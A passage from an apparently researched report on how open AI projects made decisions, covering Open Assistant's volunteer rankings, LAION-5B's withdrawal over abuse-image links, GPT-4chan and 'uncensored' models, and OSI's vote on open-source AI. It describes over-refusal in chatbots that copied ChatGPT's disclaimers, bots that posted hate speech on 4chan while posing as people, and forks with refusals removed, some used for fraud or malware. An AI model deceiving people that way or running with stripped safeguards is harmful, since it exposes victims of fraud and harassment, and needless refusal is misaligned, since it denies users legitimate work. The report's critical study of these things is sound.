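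Volunteers had much less influence rating replies under the guidelines than they would have had writing the guidelines. They had to judge a reply by how well it followed the guidelines, and LAION told them not to rank replies by their personal beliefs. A volunteer who thought chatbots should never give medical advice still had to rank a careful medical answer above a refusal, because a refusal would not have answered the question.

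The 461,292 ratings therefore show how volunteers applied a policy that somebody else had written, and can't be read as a poll on when chatbots should refuse. The volunteers' own values presumably affected the ratings where the rules were vague, such as on how much warning was enough, but we can't tell where this happened from the ratings alone. Köpf and colleagues subtitled their paper *Democratizing Large Language Model Alignment*, meaning that more researchers would have access to this kind of data. The project achieved that, but it didn't give the volunteers a vote on how the chatbot should behave.

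### Merging the rankings

Three people who rank the same replies often disagree, so the software had to merge their rankings into one. It used a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. The method compares the replies two at a time and counts how many rankers preferred each. It then accepts the results one by one, starting with the strongest majority. It skips any result that would complete a circle, such as A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so that the accepted results can be read as an order.

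Suppose nine people rank the replies A, B and C. Four rank them A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B.

| Result | Rankers for and against | What the method does |
|---|---|---|
| B beats C | 7 to 2 | Accepts it |
| A beats B | 6 to 3 | Accepts it |
| C beats A | 5 to 4 | Drops it, because it would complete a circle |

The final order is A, B, C, even though five of the nine people preferred C to A. The three majorities contradict one another, so the method overrules the narrowest, which a single ranker could have reversed.

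Open Assistant required only three rankings, and with three rankers there is never a narrowest majority to overrule when the majorities form a circle, with reply A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. If all three people put A above B, the two or more who put B above C would also put A above C, so A would beat C and there would be no circle. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs, so every result in a circle must be 2 to 1. This happens only when one person ranks the replies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Each reply then has one first place, one second place and one third place, and the method can't choose between them without an extra rule for ties.

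Köpf and colleagues don't explain how their software broke such ties, but the method can't have mattered often. If three people ranked three replies at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6 per cent, would produce a circle, and people who follow the same guidelines should agree more often than random rankers. The settings in the paper also allowed each message at most two replies. Three rankers can always settle a choice between two replies by majority, so circles could arise only when the settings allowed more than two.

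A more serious problem is that the merged ranking hides how much people disagreed. The team used it to train a reward model, a second model that gives each reply a score to predict which replies people will prefer. For each pair of replies, training reduces the quantity

$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

where $r_w$ is the score of the higher-ranked reply, $r_l$ is the score of the lower-ranked one, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The quantity gets smaller as the higher-ranked reply pulls ahead. The formula doesn't include the number of people who agreed, so a reply that won by 2 to 1 counts as much as a unanimous winner. If one ranker in three consistently preferred a refusal and the other two preferred an answer, the reward model would learn only that the answer was better.

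Köpf and colleagues call the merged ranking a "consensus opinion". At BigScience, consensus required people to address an objector's concerns before going ahead. Open Assistant's rankers worked separately and did not have to discuss their choices, so the majority's preference prevailed even when some rankers disagreed.

The rankings affected the finished models in two ways. For one version of Falcon, the team trained only on the top-ranked conversations. For some other models, the team used the reward model's scores in a further round of training. This improved results on only some tests, and the gains were less consistent than those OpenAI had reported for the same technique. Köpf and colleagues suspect this was partly because their volunteers had ranked replies written by people, whereas OpenAI's raters had ranked output from the model being trained.

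### Who the volunteers were

Köpf and colleagues announced a survey on the project's Discord server and received 270 answers. Of the respondents, 89.1 per cent identified as male, and the median age was 26. About 40 per cent were contributing to an open source project for the first time, and more than 95 per cent were glad they had contributed. But the respondents were only about 2 per cent of the volunteers, and Köpf and colleagues acknowledge that active members were more likely to see the survey and answer it. The sample is still decent evidence that the most active volunteers were largely young men.

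Volunteers completed about 46 tasks each on average, but a small number of them contributed a large share of the dataset. Köpf and colleagues say the dataset probably over-represents the values and interests of those heavy contributors. The website encouraged heavy use with points, levels and leaderboards. Volunteers earned extra points when others ranked their replies highly, which gave them a reason to write what the regular rankers liked.

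Most of the messages are in English or Spanish. Köpf and colleagues attribute the large amount of Spanish to publicity from prominent figures in Spanish-language machine learning, and they thank one of them, Carlos Santana. BigScience had a rule for adding languages, while the mix of languages at Open Assistant depended heavily on who promoted the website.

To test the moderation, the team ran Detoxify, a program that estimates how toxic a text is, on messages in five languages. The average toxicity score was 4.6 per cent for 3,422 deleted messages and 1.0 per cent for 71,359 retained ones. For sexually explicit content, the averages were 1.4 and 0.2 per cent. The deleted messages were therefore more toxic on average, but most of them can't have been very toxic. Köpf and colleagues suggest that moderators may have deleted some for factual errors or poor grammar, and others were removed because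 they were replies to a deleted message.

This test can't show whether volunteers refused the right requests, because polite instructions for making a poison could get a low toxicity score and a frank answer about sexual health a high one. The labels are also hard to interpret. Köpf and colleagues treated "not appropriate" as a sign of toxicity, but LAION's definition of the label, when applied to a user's message, was that the message lacked a clear request. Volunteers who had read the definition would have used the label differently from those who went by its name.

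The team also gave one of its models parts of several political tests that other researchers had used on ChatGPT. It asked each question several times and used the most common answer. The model gave more politically balanced and varied answers than ChatGPT, which the tests had placed slightly to the left. Köpf and colleagues call these results very preliminary. A model that answers inconsistently could also score near the centre, and the team didn't report how the model answered before fine-tuning. The results therefore can't show whether the balance came from the volunteers, the guideline about giving two viewpoints, or the text the base model learned from.

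### Why the project ended

Kilcher announced the end of Open Assistant in a video on 24 October 2023. According to Willison's summary in *OpenAssistant is Completed*, the team considered the project a success because other developers had trained models on its dataset, but could no longer justify the work of running the servers and moderating. The open website had brought in thousands of volunteers, and people had to check what they wrote for as long as the site stayed open.

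Some supporters were angry about how the project ended. In *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, JuliaBonita complained that the founders had promised a revolution and then stopped communicating. One volunteer replied that everybody was busy with jobs and other commitments, and that there had been an announcement on Discord in late September. JuliaBonita answered that less than 1 per cent of the people who cared about the project used Discord. She gave no evidence for the figure, but relying on Discord left out anyone who had contributed only through the website.

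A team member explained more plainly in the same thread that the founders all had other obligations and that too few qualified volunteers wanted to contribute or take over the management. They invited anyone who wanted to revive the project to get in touch. Neither this reply nor Willison's summary mentions a volunteer vote on whether to close.

Anyone who disagreed could still copy the code and the data, but not the servers, which companies had helped to provide. Another commenter, whose graphics card had 11 gigabytes of memory, pointed out that people who can't run a model at home depend on whoever pays for the machines. The online chatbot shut down, but LAION still offers the models and three datasets of conversations for download. The last full dataset, oasst2, includes messages volunteers submitted up to 5 November 2023. In January 2026 the European Open Source AI Index's *Open Assistant*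 entry still listed the original dataset, the training code and the weights of a 12-billion-parameter model as available, though some records of the hardware had gone offline.

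## LAION-5B: withdrawing a dataset after illegal images were found

LAION, the German nonprofit that sponsored Open Assistant, is better known for datasets of captioned images, which developers use to train image generators. The largest, LAION-5B, came out in March 2022. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version eight months later.

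LAION grew out of an attempt by volunteers to copy DALL-E, an image generator that OpenAI had not released. Christoph Schuhmann, a high school teacher in Hamburg, led the work with what Gulf News calls a small team of volunteers. LAION is a registered association, and Helmholtz's *Artificial Intelligence for All!* (2023) names two researchers from the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, a public institute, among LAION's co-founders. On the site of Falling Walls, a science foundation, LAION says that more than 25,000 people have joined its Discord server. However, they couldn't see the research on LAION's private server.

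### Links instead of images

The team started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and picked out images with alt text, the short description that a website can attach to an image for people who can't see it. Software then downloaded each image and used CLIP, an OpenAI model, to score how well the image matched its text (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022, *LAION-5B*). The team dropped about 90 per cent of some 50 billion candidates for scoring too low, which left 5.85 billion.

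LAION published the web address of each image with its caption, its size and several scores, but not the image itself. Anyone who wanted to train a model had to download the images from their original sites. LAION's free software made this fairly easy, and Beaumont (2022) wrote in the release announcement, *LAION-5B*, that ten machines could download everything in a week. Schuhmann and colleagues pointed out that an image deleted from the web would drop out of the dataset, but deletion did not affect copies people had already downloaded.

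Volunteers did the work. For LAION-400M, a smaller dataset from 2021, many ran the downloading software themselves. Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, also thanked "friends and relatives that did not know what they were helping with". Because the software had to download an image before checking it, some of these helpers' machines may have briefly held illegal images without their owners knowing.

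### Why LAION tagged sexual images

LAION tried to remove illegal images but kept legal pornography and other offensive material. One program estimated how likely each image was to be sexual and flagged about 3 per cent of the dataset. Another screened for violence, hate and other disturbing content. Schuhmann and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to study this material and develop better filters. They also argued that automatic filters make mistakes and that people from different cultures disagree about what is inappropriate, so users should decide what to leave out. EleutherAI had made a similar case for documenting offensive text in the Pile.

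Critics had already objected to LAION-400M. In October 2021 Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe published a paper on misogyny, pornography and stereotypes in datasets of this kind. After training the image generator Imagen on LAION-400M, Google's developers audited the dataset and judged it unfit for public use.

LAION responded with better tags and a warning to use LAION-5B only for academic research. Schuhmann and colleagues wrote that putting a model into production with the dataset as it stood was "neither safe nor responsible". But LAION released the links under a Creative Commons licence that allows any use with attribution, so the warning wasn't binding. Stability AI had sponsored the dataset, and developers used parts of it to train the company's image generator, Stable Diffusion. The paper containing the warning also cites Stable Diffusion as evidence that the dataset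 is useful.

People who study filters need examples of what the filters should catch, but that doesn't explain why everyone else should get the material by default. LAION could have published a filtered dataset for general use and offered the rest to researchers who asked for it.

LAION was also too confident in its filter for illegal images. When the team checked 3,456 entries from LAION-400M by hand, it found that the dataset's tags had missed 8 of the 12 sexual images. Schuhmann concluded that such images were too rare to be an issue, at less than 1 per cent. But 12 in 3,456 would mean about 1.4 million in the whole dataset, though a sample this small gives only a rough estimate. The filter checked only images tagged as sexual or uncertain, so it would have skipped any illegal ones tagged as safe. LAION built a more accurate classifier for LAION-5B, but in 2023 it still cited the 2021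 procedure as its protection against illegal material.

Outside reviewers didn't stop the release either. The University of Washington's office for research on human subjects told the team the work needed no review because the data was public and the researchers had no contact with the people in the pictures. Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, found no serious problems.

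### Warnings before the report

LAION's leaders knew that illegal links might have got through. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) quotes a public Discord message from 2021 in which Richard Vencu, the lead engineer, wrote that the team had tried to remove them but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 a user reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset. Seven months later, one of LAION-5B's engineers replied that the link was dead but they had removed the entry anyway.

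LAION had asked users to explore the dataset and report anything the filters had missed. This works for racist captions or poor labels, but the law generally forbids people from searching for images of child abuse, even to report them. LAION's invitation couldn't replace a check by an organisation with permission to handle such images, and LAION hadn't arranged one before release. David Thiel, the Observatory's chief technologist, said in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), that people had long traded anecdotes about bad material in the dataset, but nobody had measured it. He thinks a child-safety organisation could have helped LAION filter out all the known images.

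### The Stanford report

Thiel began his investigation in September 2023 after a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes how he compared images with databases of digital fingerprints, which identify known abuse images without anyone looking at them. He also used software to find further candidates. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to view such material, checked suspected cases where possible. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* confirms that the Observatory's researchers viewed none of the material.

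The report counted 3,226 suspected images, 1,008 of which outside experts had confirmed. That is less than one entry in a million, but anyone who had downloaded the full set of images without special precautions almost certainly possessed some illegal ones. Thiel thought the count was too low, partly because about 30 per cent of the links he checked no longer worked. His "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

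On 19 December, the day before the report came out, LAION (2023) announced that it was temporarily taking down all its datasets "in an abundance of caution". It added that, after talking with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it believed the law required the illegal data to be deleted immediately.

LAION (2024) later complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg and not from Stanford. Security researchers normally warn whoever is responsible before they tell the press, so that the problem can be fixed first. Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not contacted LAION. The complaint is fair, since LAION could evidently take the dataset down within a day and might have done so weeks earlier. But the seven-month wait over the 2022 report gave outsiders little reason to expect a quick response.

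### The cleaned version

LAION released Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024. In early 2023 it had computed fingerprints of the dataset's images to detect whether someone had swapped the image behind a link. To find the illegal links without opening them, it compared these fingerprints with more than 16 million from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and with a list from Thiel. It removed 2,236 matching links. At the request of Human Rights Watch, it also removed 399 links to images that might reveal private information about children, although it could confirm this for only some of them.

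LAION's search is good evidence that the dataset held few exact copies of known abuse images, but it can't rule out Thiel's higher estimate. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to known images, since many links were probably dead, and says this refutes claims of many thousands. That goes too far, because LAION's fingerprints match only identical files and so miss altered copies, and no list includes unreported images. Thiel's list of 3,114 fingerprints produced only 1,714 matches, a difference that LAION doesn't explain.

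Publishing a cleaned list also carried a risk, because people could compare it with the old one to see which links had been removed. Thiel had warned that removing only the illegal links would create a guide to them. LAION removed about 65 million entries in all, selected by their tags and captions, so that the illegal links would be hard to pick out. A stricter version leaves out about 176 million, including most of the pornography.

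LAION now applies the stricter rule to all datasets it derives from LAION-5B, which largely reverses its earlier policy of leaving sexual material for users to filter. People who want either version must state their affiliation and agree to use it for research. However, both versions have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so LAION's advice against commercial use is still not binding.

### Copies and trained models

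LAION could take down its own files, but copies of LAION-5B were already circulating publicly. The Eye, the archive that had also hosted Books3, had a full copy at the time of release, and everyone who had downloaded the images kept them on their own machines. LAION could only urge these people to delete their copies or clean them by comparing them with the new version. Only the sites hosting the original images could remove them from the web, and LAION noted with concern that about 1,000 of the links still worked more than a year after it had assembled the dataset.

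Removing a link also does not change a model that has already learned from the image. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm came from the models. He estimated that people had made thousands of versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone, and he wanted websites to stop distributing any that lacked safeguards. Nine days after the report, he knew of no site that had removed any.

Better removal of illegal links might not have prevented this harm. Thiel cautioned in his report that the abuse images did not necessarily have a drastic effect on what the models could produce. He also blamed developers for training early models on a broad selection of the dataset, including material that LAION had tagged as sexual. Stability AI replied that it had trained its own models on a filtered subset and that another company, Runway, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5. If Thiel is right about the early models,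 leaving the filtering to users failed in an important case, because the developers of those models did not filter enough.

### Who made the decisions

The release announcement credits Schuhmann with leading the project and building the safety classifier, and Romain Beaumont with running the software that added the tags. It describes one decision made by consensus: the team disagreed about whether small transparent text counted as a watermark, so it chose a detector by "consensual judgment". The announcement doesn't describe how the decision to keep pornography was made, but the people who built the tags presumably made it themselves.

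LAION announced the withdrawal and the re-release in the association's name, and neither statement mentions a vote or a consultation with volunteers. The withdrawal hardly needed either, because LAION believed the law required it to delete the illegal data, and it could restore the dataset if the report turned out to be wrong.

LAION had eight months to prepare the re-release, however, and couldn't recall the new version once people had copied it. It could have asked volunteers whether to keep pornography in one version, or whether to abandon the dataset, as Thiel had suggested to 404 Media. Outside organisations influenced the re-release more clearly than volunteers did, because LAION used their lists to decide which links to remove as illegal.

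### Kneschke's copyright case

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION for copying one of his pictures. LAION couldn't defend itself just by saying that it published only links, because its software had downloaded the picture from a photo agency's website to compare the image with its caption. According to 404 Media, a German stock photographer, evidently Kneschke, had asked LAION in April 2023 to exclude his photos, and LAION sent him an invoice for $979 for making an unjustified claim.

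A Hamburg court dismissed the lawsuit in September 2024, and the city's higher regional court rejected Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the higher court's press release, gives two independent grounds, one of which is that German law lets anyone copy works for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form. The agency's website prohibited automated access, but in ordinary prose. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, a law firm's summary, explains that the court judged this by the technology of 2021, when software could not interpret such a notice. A court might therefore treat the same notice differently for a dataset collected today.

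The court's other ground was an exception for scientific research. It held that making the dataset counted as research, even though companies could also use it, because no company had decisive influence over LAION. A volunteer project that let a sponsor control its decisions could therefore lose this protection.

Kneschke appealed again, this time to the Federal Court of Justice (Preiss, 2025, *Laion AI image scraping row escalates as photographer appeals to top German*). The hearing is set for 3 September 2026 (CEPIC, 2026, *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case*).

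Kneschke sued the association, not Schuhmann or the volunteers who had helped collect the images. BigScience had no legal entity to sue. LAION's legal form let outsiders hold the association responsible, but it didn't give the volunteers a say in what they might have to defend. The case concerns only copyright, so it doesn't settle who would be liable for the links to illegal images.

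## GPT-4chan and "uncensored" models: settling disagreement by making another version

Developers can't recall a model's weights once they've released them, just as LAION couldn't recall copies of its dataset. People who dislike a project's decisions can therefore fork the model, whether they lost an argument about refusals or were never consulted. They don't have to persuade anyone, and the original stays as it was.

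### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher explains AI research on YouTube and later helped found Open Assistant. In 2022 he fine-tuned GPT-J, which EleutherAI had released a year earlier, on a public dataset of posts from "Politically Incorrect", a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where racist, antisemitic and misogynist posts are common. He didn't need EleutherAI's permission. According to Andrey Kurenkov's account in The Gradient (2022), bots running the model then wrote more than 30,000 posts on the board in a few days, posing as people, and on 3 June Kilcher revealed this in a video and put the model, GPT-4chan, on Hugging Face for anyone to download. He didn't release the code for the bots. The model's documentation warned that it would very likely produce hate speech and strongly recommended against using it in the real world without strict limits.

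Part of the argument took place on the model's page. In *Decision to Post*, KCramer asked why Kilcher had let the model publish so many unfiltered messages. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, accepted that people might build and test such a model, but wanted access limited to researchers who registered and described their project, as is common with medical data. Kilcher asked for a concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible but GPT-J, or "a simple database of swear words", did not.

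EleutherAI had defended its own releases with much the same argument, that one more model added little to what was already available. The argument works for a single insult, which anyone can write, but less well for the thousands of convincing messages that Kilcher had just shown the model could produce. Kilcher replied that most websites require a login and that even 4chan had blocked him. Kurenkov answered in The Gradient that the release still did the first several steps of the work for anyone who wanted a hate speech bot. He also thought it absurd to demand proof of harm within days of the release.

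Kilcher also claimed that GPT-4chan had some scientific value because it slightly outscored GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Kurenkov pointed out that all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so the fine-tuning may only have made the answers more random. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) considers the result a legitimate criticism of the test. But Kilcher could have published the score without releasing the model.

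### Hugging Face changes its mind

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, joined the discussion and called the bot experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". But after "a lot of internal debate", the company had decided to keep the model, provided Kilcher's documentation and video warned clearly about its problems. It had also switched off the feature that let visitors try the model on the page. Delangue thought GPT-4chan could help researchers study a part of the web that already ends up in training data.

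Users replied that anyone planning automated harassment would download the model, so switching off the demonstration did little. Hugging Face was already working on a way to restrict access, and several people wanted the model taken down until that was ready. On 7 June Delangue announced that staff had "rushed a first version" (Fortune, 2022). Soon afterwards Hugging Face disabled access altogether.

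By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and one of them had posted links to a complete copy elsewhere. According to a Hugging Face employee whom Kurenkov quotes, Kilcher had contacted the company before the release, and it probably should have asked him to wait. Intervening then would have been most effective, because nobody else had a copy yet.

The critics evidently influenced Hugging Face, but only by persuading or embarrassing it. Delangue mentions no vote, outside reviewer or appeal in his account. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quotes a call for Hugging Face, as the model's "custodian", to set up an ethics review process.

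On 21 June two Stanford professors, Liang and Reich (2022), circulated an open letter condemning Kilcher for deploying the bots deceptively. They acknowledged that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, but wrote that "the AI community" lacked norms for responsible development and had to condemn clear violations. By early July 360 people had signed, including Kurenkov, so his account isn't neutral. Vee asks whether such a community exists. Most signatories came from universities and established companies, while thousands or perhaps millions of enthusiasts use the same free tools. Kilcher had worked outside any institution, so no ethics board had authority over him. The letter could hurt his reputation, but it couldn't bind him or anyone else who wanted to do the same.

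Others repeated the idea. In 2025 v2ray offered a new 4chan model, *GPT4chan-8B*, on Hugging Face under the permissive MIT licence. frzr-labs grants access to another remake, *Yotsuba*, case by case, and only to "verifiably legitimate researchers, institutions and safety engineering teams". This is close to what Oakden-Rayner had asked for. But one maker's voluntary rule does little to keep such models from the public while another maker lets people copy a similar one freely.

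### The case for "uncensored" models

In 2023 developers began publishing versions of general-purpose chatbots that refuse far fewer requests. The best-known developer is Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer who altered WizardLM and several other models derived from Meta's LLaMA.

Hartford begins *Uncensored Models* by explaining where the refusals came from. Open Assistant's volunteers had guidelines about them, but many other developers trained their models on ChatGPT's answers and copied its refusals too. Hartford thinks they also copied a progressive American outlook. A conversation on Hugging Face supports the point about refusals. In *Does it say "as an AI"?*, jackboot asked whether a model was full of refusals and disclaimers. The reply was that nobody had intended to include such phrases, but that the model probably had the same safety training as the models it was built from.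 So some users objected to a policy that the model's developers had never discussed.

Hartford accepts that a public chatbot should decline dangerous questions. His case for uncensored models is about those that people run themselves. He argues that no single set of values is correct, and that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve a model of their own. To build these, he argues, developers need a starting point without somebody else's values in it. He also argues that refusals get in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it, and of harmless curiosity. Finally, he argues that a model on his own computer should answer when he asks, just as a toaster toasts when its owner wants.

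The argument about legitimate work is the most convincing, since novelists have asked models for a scene and received a lecture. The cultural argument supports making models with particular values, such as a Muslim or a Christian model. Hartford made a model that refuses almost nothing, and somebody still has to add those values to it. It is also unclear whether that starting point is neutral. Hartford set out to remove biased answers as well as refusals, and a commenter asked how he could recognise bias without substituting his own.

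The main objection to the ownership argument is that the owner may not be the person who gets hurt. In his notice on *Wizard Vicuna 13B Uncensored*, Hartford holds users responsible for what they do with the model, as they would be with a knife, a gun or a car. This assigns blame reasonably, but it doesn't help a fraud victim, who never agreed to the risk and may never find out who was responsible. Many countries also require a licence for a gun or a car because punishing people afterwards isn't enough. The argument has trouble even when the owner is the one at risk, as a suicidal person using their own computer would be. When 404 Media reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had given Hartford a grant, its headline emphasised that such models would tell people how to kill themselves.

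### Complaints against Hartford's models

A Hugging Face activity page lists a report titled "Legal issue(s)" against Hartford's WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, with 11 comments. Supporters saw the dispute as persecution. In the title of a popular Reddit post listed on the site *LLM Finetuning*, the poster accuses a Hugging Face user of harassing Hartford and trying to get him fired and the model removed. The title alone isn't enough to judge whether the accusation was fair.

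On 11 May 2023, *update license* (Ezi, 2023) proposed changing the model's licence label from "Apache 2.0" to "other", and the page now has the new label. The model stayed available, so Hugging Face treated it quite differently from GPT-4chan, though no public explanation compares the two. One plausible reason is that Kilcher had already used his model to deceive people, whereas Hartford had published a tool that others might misuse.

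Forking also changes who takes part in later arguments. In *THIS MODEL IS UNETHICAL*, a user jokingly threatened to call the internet police about an uncensored model. Nearly everyone who answered joined in the joke or praised the model, presumably because people who dislike such models don't download them. One user wrote that people should be free "to choose their own values". On the other side, jackboot said they would "pass" on a model full of disclaimers. If people who object to one version use another, the makers of the first hear fewer objections and have less reason to reconsider.

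### How many there are

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face by tracing which models and datasets each one came from. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 12,360 related entries published between January 2024 and early March 2026. In both studies, most entries are copies compressed to run on ordinary computers. 10a Labs found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, so the number of distinct models is in the thousands. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers about two million models on the site, which would put the uncensored ones at well under 1 per cent.

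Developers published about 89 original uncensored models a month until a tool that automated the work came out in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. More than 1,000 accounts have published at least one, most of them only one.

It is harder to say how many people use them. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or roughly 179 million in total. But they count any model without proper safeguards, including base models that never had refusals to remove. Five of these base models, including GPT-J and Mistral-7B, account for about 50 million downloads. The total therefore greatly overstates demand for forks like Hartford's. It may also overstate the number of users, since one person can download a model many times.

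10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub that run or recommend an uncensored model. About 30 per cent used Hartford's Dolphin family. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37 per cent. Of all the programs, 25 per cent were explicitly malicious, meant for purposes such as fraud or making malware, and the other 75 per cent could be used for good or bad ends. An AI model classified the programs and no person checked the results, so these shares are rough. They also leave out people who use a model privately.

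Despite their name, uncensored models still refuse some requests. Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful requests to 84 uncensored models and 22 ordinary ones. The uncensored models answered 69 per cent without a refusal, compared with 23 per cent for the ordinary models.

### What a fork can't settle

Forking works well when the consequences stay with the user. If one writer wants violent scenes and another doesn't, each can choose a different model. It works badly for disputes over fraud or harassment. People who favour stricter refusals can publish a stricter model, but that won't protect them from somebody using a looser one. What a malicious user can do depends largely on the least restrictive version that is easy to get, however many people prefer caution.

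A developer who regrets a release is in the same position. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2 and deleted it within hours because they had missed a required safety test. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, users had already uploaded copies to GitHub and Hugging Face, which in effect kept the model released despite Microsoft's decision.

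That leaves hosts with much of the remaining influence, because they can't eliminate a model but they do affect how easy it is to find and install. 10a Labs attributes Dolphin's popularity mainly to its place in the catalogue of Ollama, a program for running models at home that can install it with one command. New applications also multiplied before the surge in new models, at about the time Ollama's catalogue matured. The people who run such a catalogue therefore have more say over which models people use than most model makers do.

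Hosts could also act against the accounts that compress and repost models, since three of them produced 52 per cent of the copies. But this would affect much ordinary work, as uncensored models made up only 6 per cent of the output at one of the three. Another of the three is no longer on Hugging Face, and neither are its models. 10a Labs doesn't say who removed the account, and copies of the models remain elsewhere.

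Licences have only partly restrained people. Lin and colleagues studied web applications that run on uncensored models and found that people were using at least a quarter of the underlying open models in breach of their licences. Enforcing these licences is no easier than enforcing BLOOM's. The criminal law covers fraud and threats whichever model wrote them, but when a model runs on a private computer, its developer has no record to give the police.

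According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face acts on uncensored models only after users report them, rather than screening for them in advance. About 17 per cent of those they found had a label marking them as unsuitable for some audiences, which doesn't prevent a download. Relying on reports also favours people who already know the site. Someone who receives a fraudulent email usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, or which one, so they wouldn't know what to report.

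## The Open Source Initiative and Debian: voting on whether training data must be open

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) and Debian don't build AI models, but this report includes them because they decide what counts as open or free software. Both have had to consider whether a model counts if its makers publish the weights but not the training data. They also published their votes on questions about AI, which the model projects rarely did.

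The dispute is over what counts as a model's source code. OSI's rules for software require source code to be in the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify the program. For an ordinary program, that is the text the programmer wrote, which is then converted into machine instructions. Training produces a model's weights from data, so some people regard the data as part of the source. Others point out that people usually modify a model by fine-tuning its existing weights, and conclude that the weights can be the source.

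### How OSI's working groups voted

OSI began consulting on a definition of open source AI in 2022. It first proposed to finish in 2025, but its partners worried that the term would lose its clear meaning before then and that European regulators would write their own definition. The board therefore set a deadline of October 2024. OSI wanted support from people who build, deploy and use AI systems, and from people affected by them. It also wanted some existing systems to meet the definition, which made a very strict one unlikely from the start.

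In early 2024 Do Big Good, a consultancy OSI had hired, convened four working groups to examine one system each: BLOOM, Meta's Llama 2, EleutherAI's Pythia suite of research models, and the image-processing software library OpenCV. Some members had answered public calls, and Do Big Good recruited others, especially women, people of colour, and people from Asia and the global South. According to OSI, everyone who volunteered for a role got one.

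*Report from BLOOM working group* lists nine members:

- George Barbosa of the Oswaldo Cruz Foundation in Brazil
- Daniel Brumund and Deshni Govender of FAIR Forward, a programme of the German development agency GIZ
- Danish Contractor of BLOOM's own model governance group
- Abdoulaye Diack of Google
- Jaan Li of the University of Tartu and Phare Health
- Jean-Pierre Lorre of the French software company LINAGORA
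- Ofentse Phuti of Women in Machine Learning and Data Science in Gaborone
- Caleb Fianku Quao of Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana

The members went through a list of components, such as code, datasets and documentation. For each one, they voted on whether a person needed it to use, study, modify or share the system. OSI had taken these four freedoms from the free software movement. Members entered their initials in a public spreadsheet, so anyone could see who had voted for what. The BLOOM group's tallies included these:

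| Component | Use | Study | Modify | Share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting tools | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Code for running the model | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Weights | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| Training, validation and testing code | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| Code for preparing the data | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Training data | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Research paper | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

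No component got more than five votes for any purpose, so probably only five of the nine members voted. If so, all five thought people need the training data to study BLOOM, and three thought people need it to modify the model.

Some answers are strange. Only one member marked the weights as necessary for using BLOOM, though nobody can run the model without them. Members must have understood the question differently or filled in the table quickly, so we can't learn much from small differences between the totals.

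### From tallies to a definition

The facilitator added up the votes across all four groups and all four freedoms, and sorted the components by comparing each total with the average. *Report on working group recommendations* lists the weights and the training code as "required", the code for preparing data as "likely required", and the training data as "maybe required". OSI then required only the components rated "likely required" or higher. This excluded the training data but included the code for preparing it, although the BLOOM group had given both the same total.

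A participant asked how OSI had chosen where to draw the line. The facilitator answered that the votes dropped sharply at that point. But OSI later called the line arbitrary and described it as a way to test whether a definition that didn't require training data would let in models that clearly weren't open, such as Llama 2.

Volunteers tested OSI's definition on 13 systems. Most couldn't finish their reviews because they couldn't find the documents they needed, but OSI got enough results for a first list. Pythia, T5 from Google, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, and two models from a project called LLM360 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because their makers had not supplied required components. BLOOM and StarCoder2 did not pass because their licences restricted use, but they would have passed under a different licence.

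The test showed that OSI could leave out the training data and still get a plausible list, but not that people can study or modify a model properly without the data, which was the question the working groups had voted on. A participant pointed out on OSI's forum that requiring openly licensed data would also have excluded Pythia, because EleutherAI had trained it on text that often had no open licence. None of the language models in the working groups would then have qualified, and OSI's board had asked for real examples.

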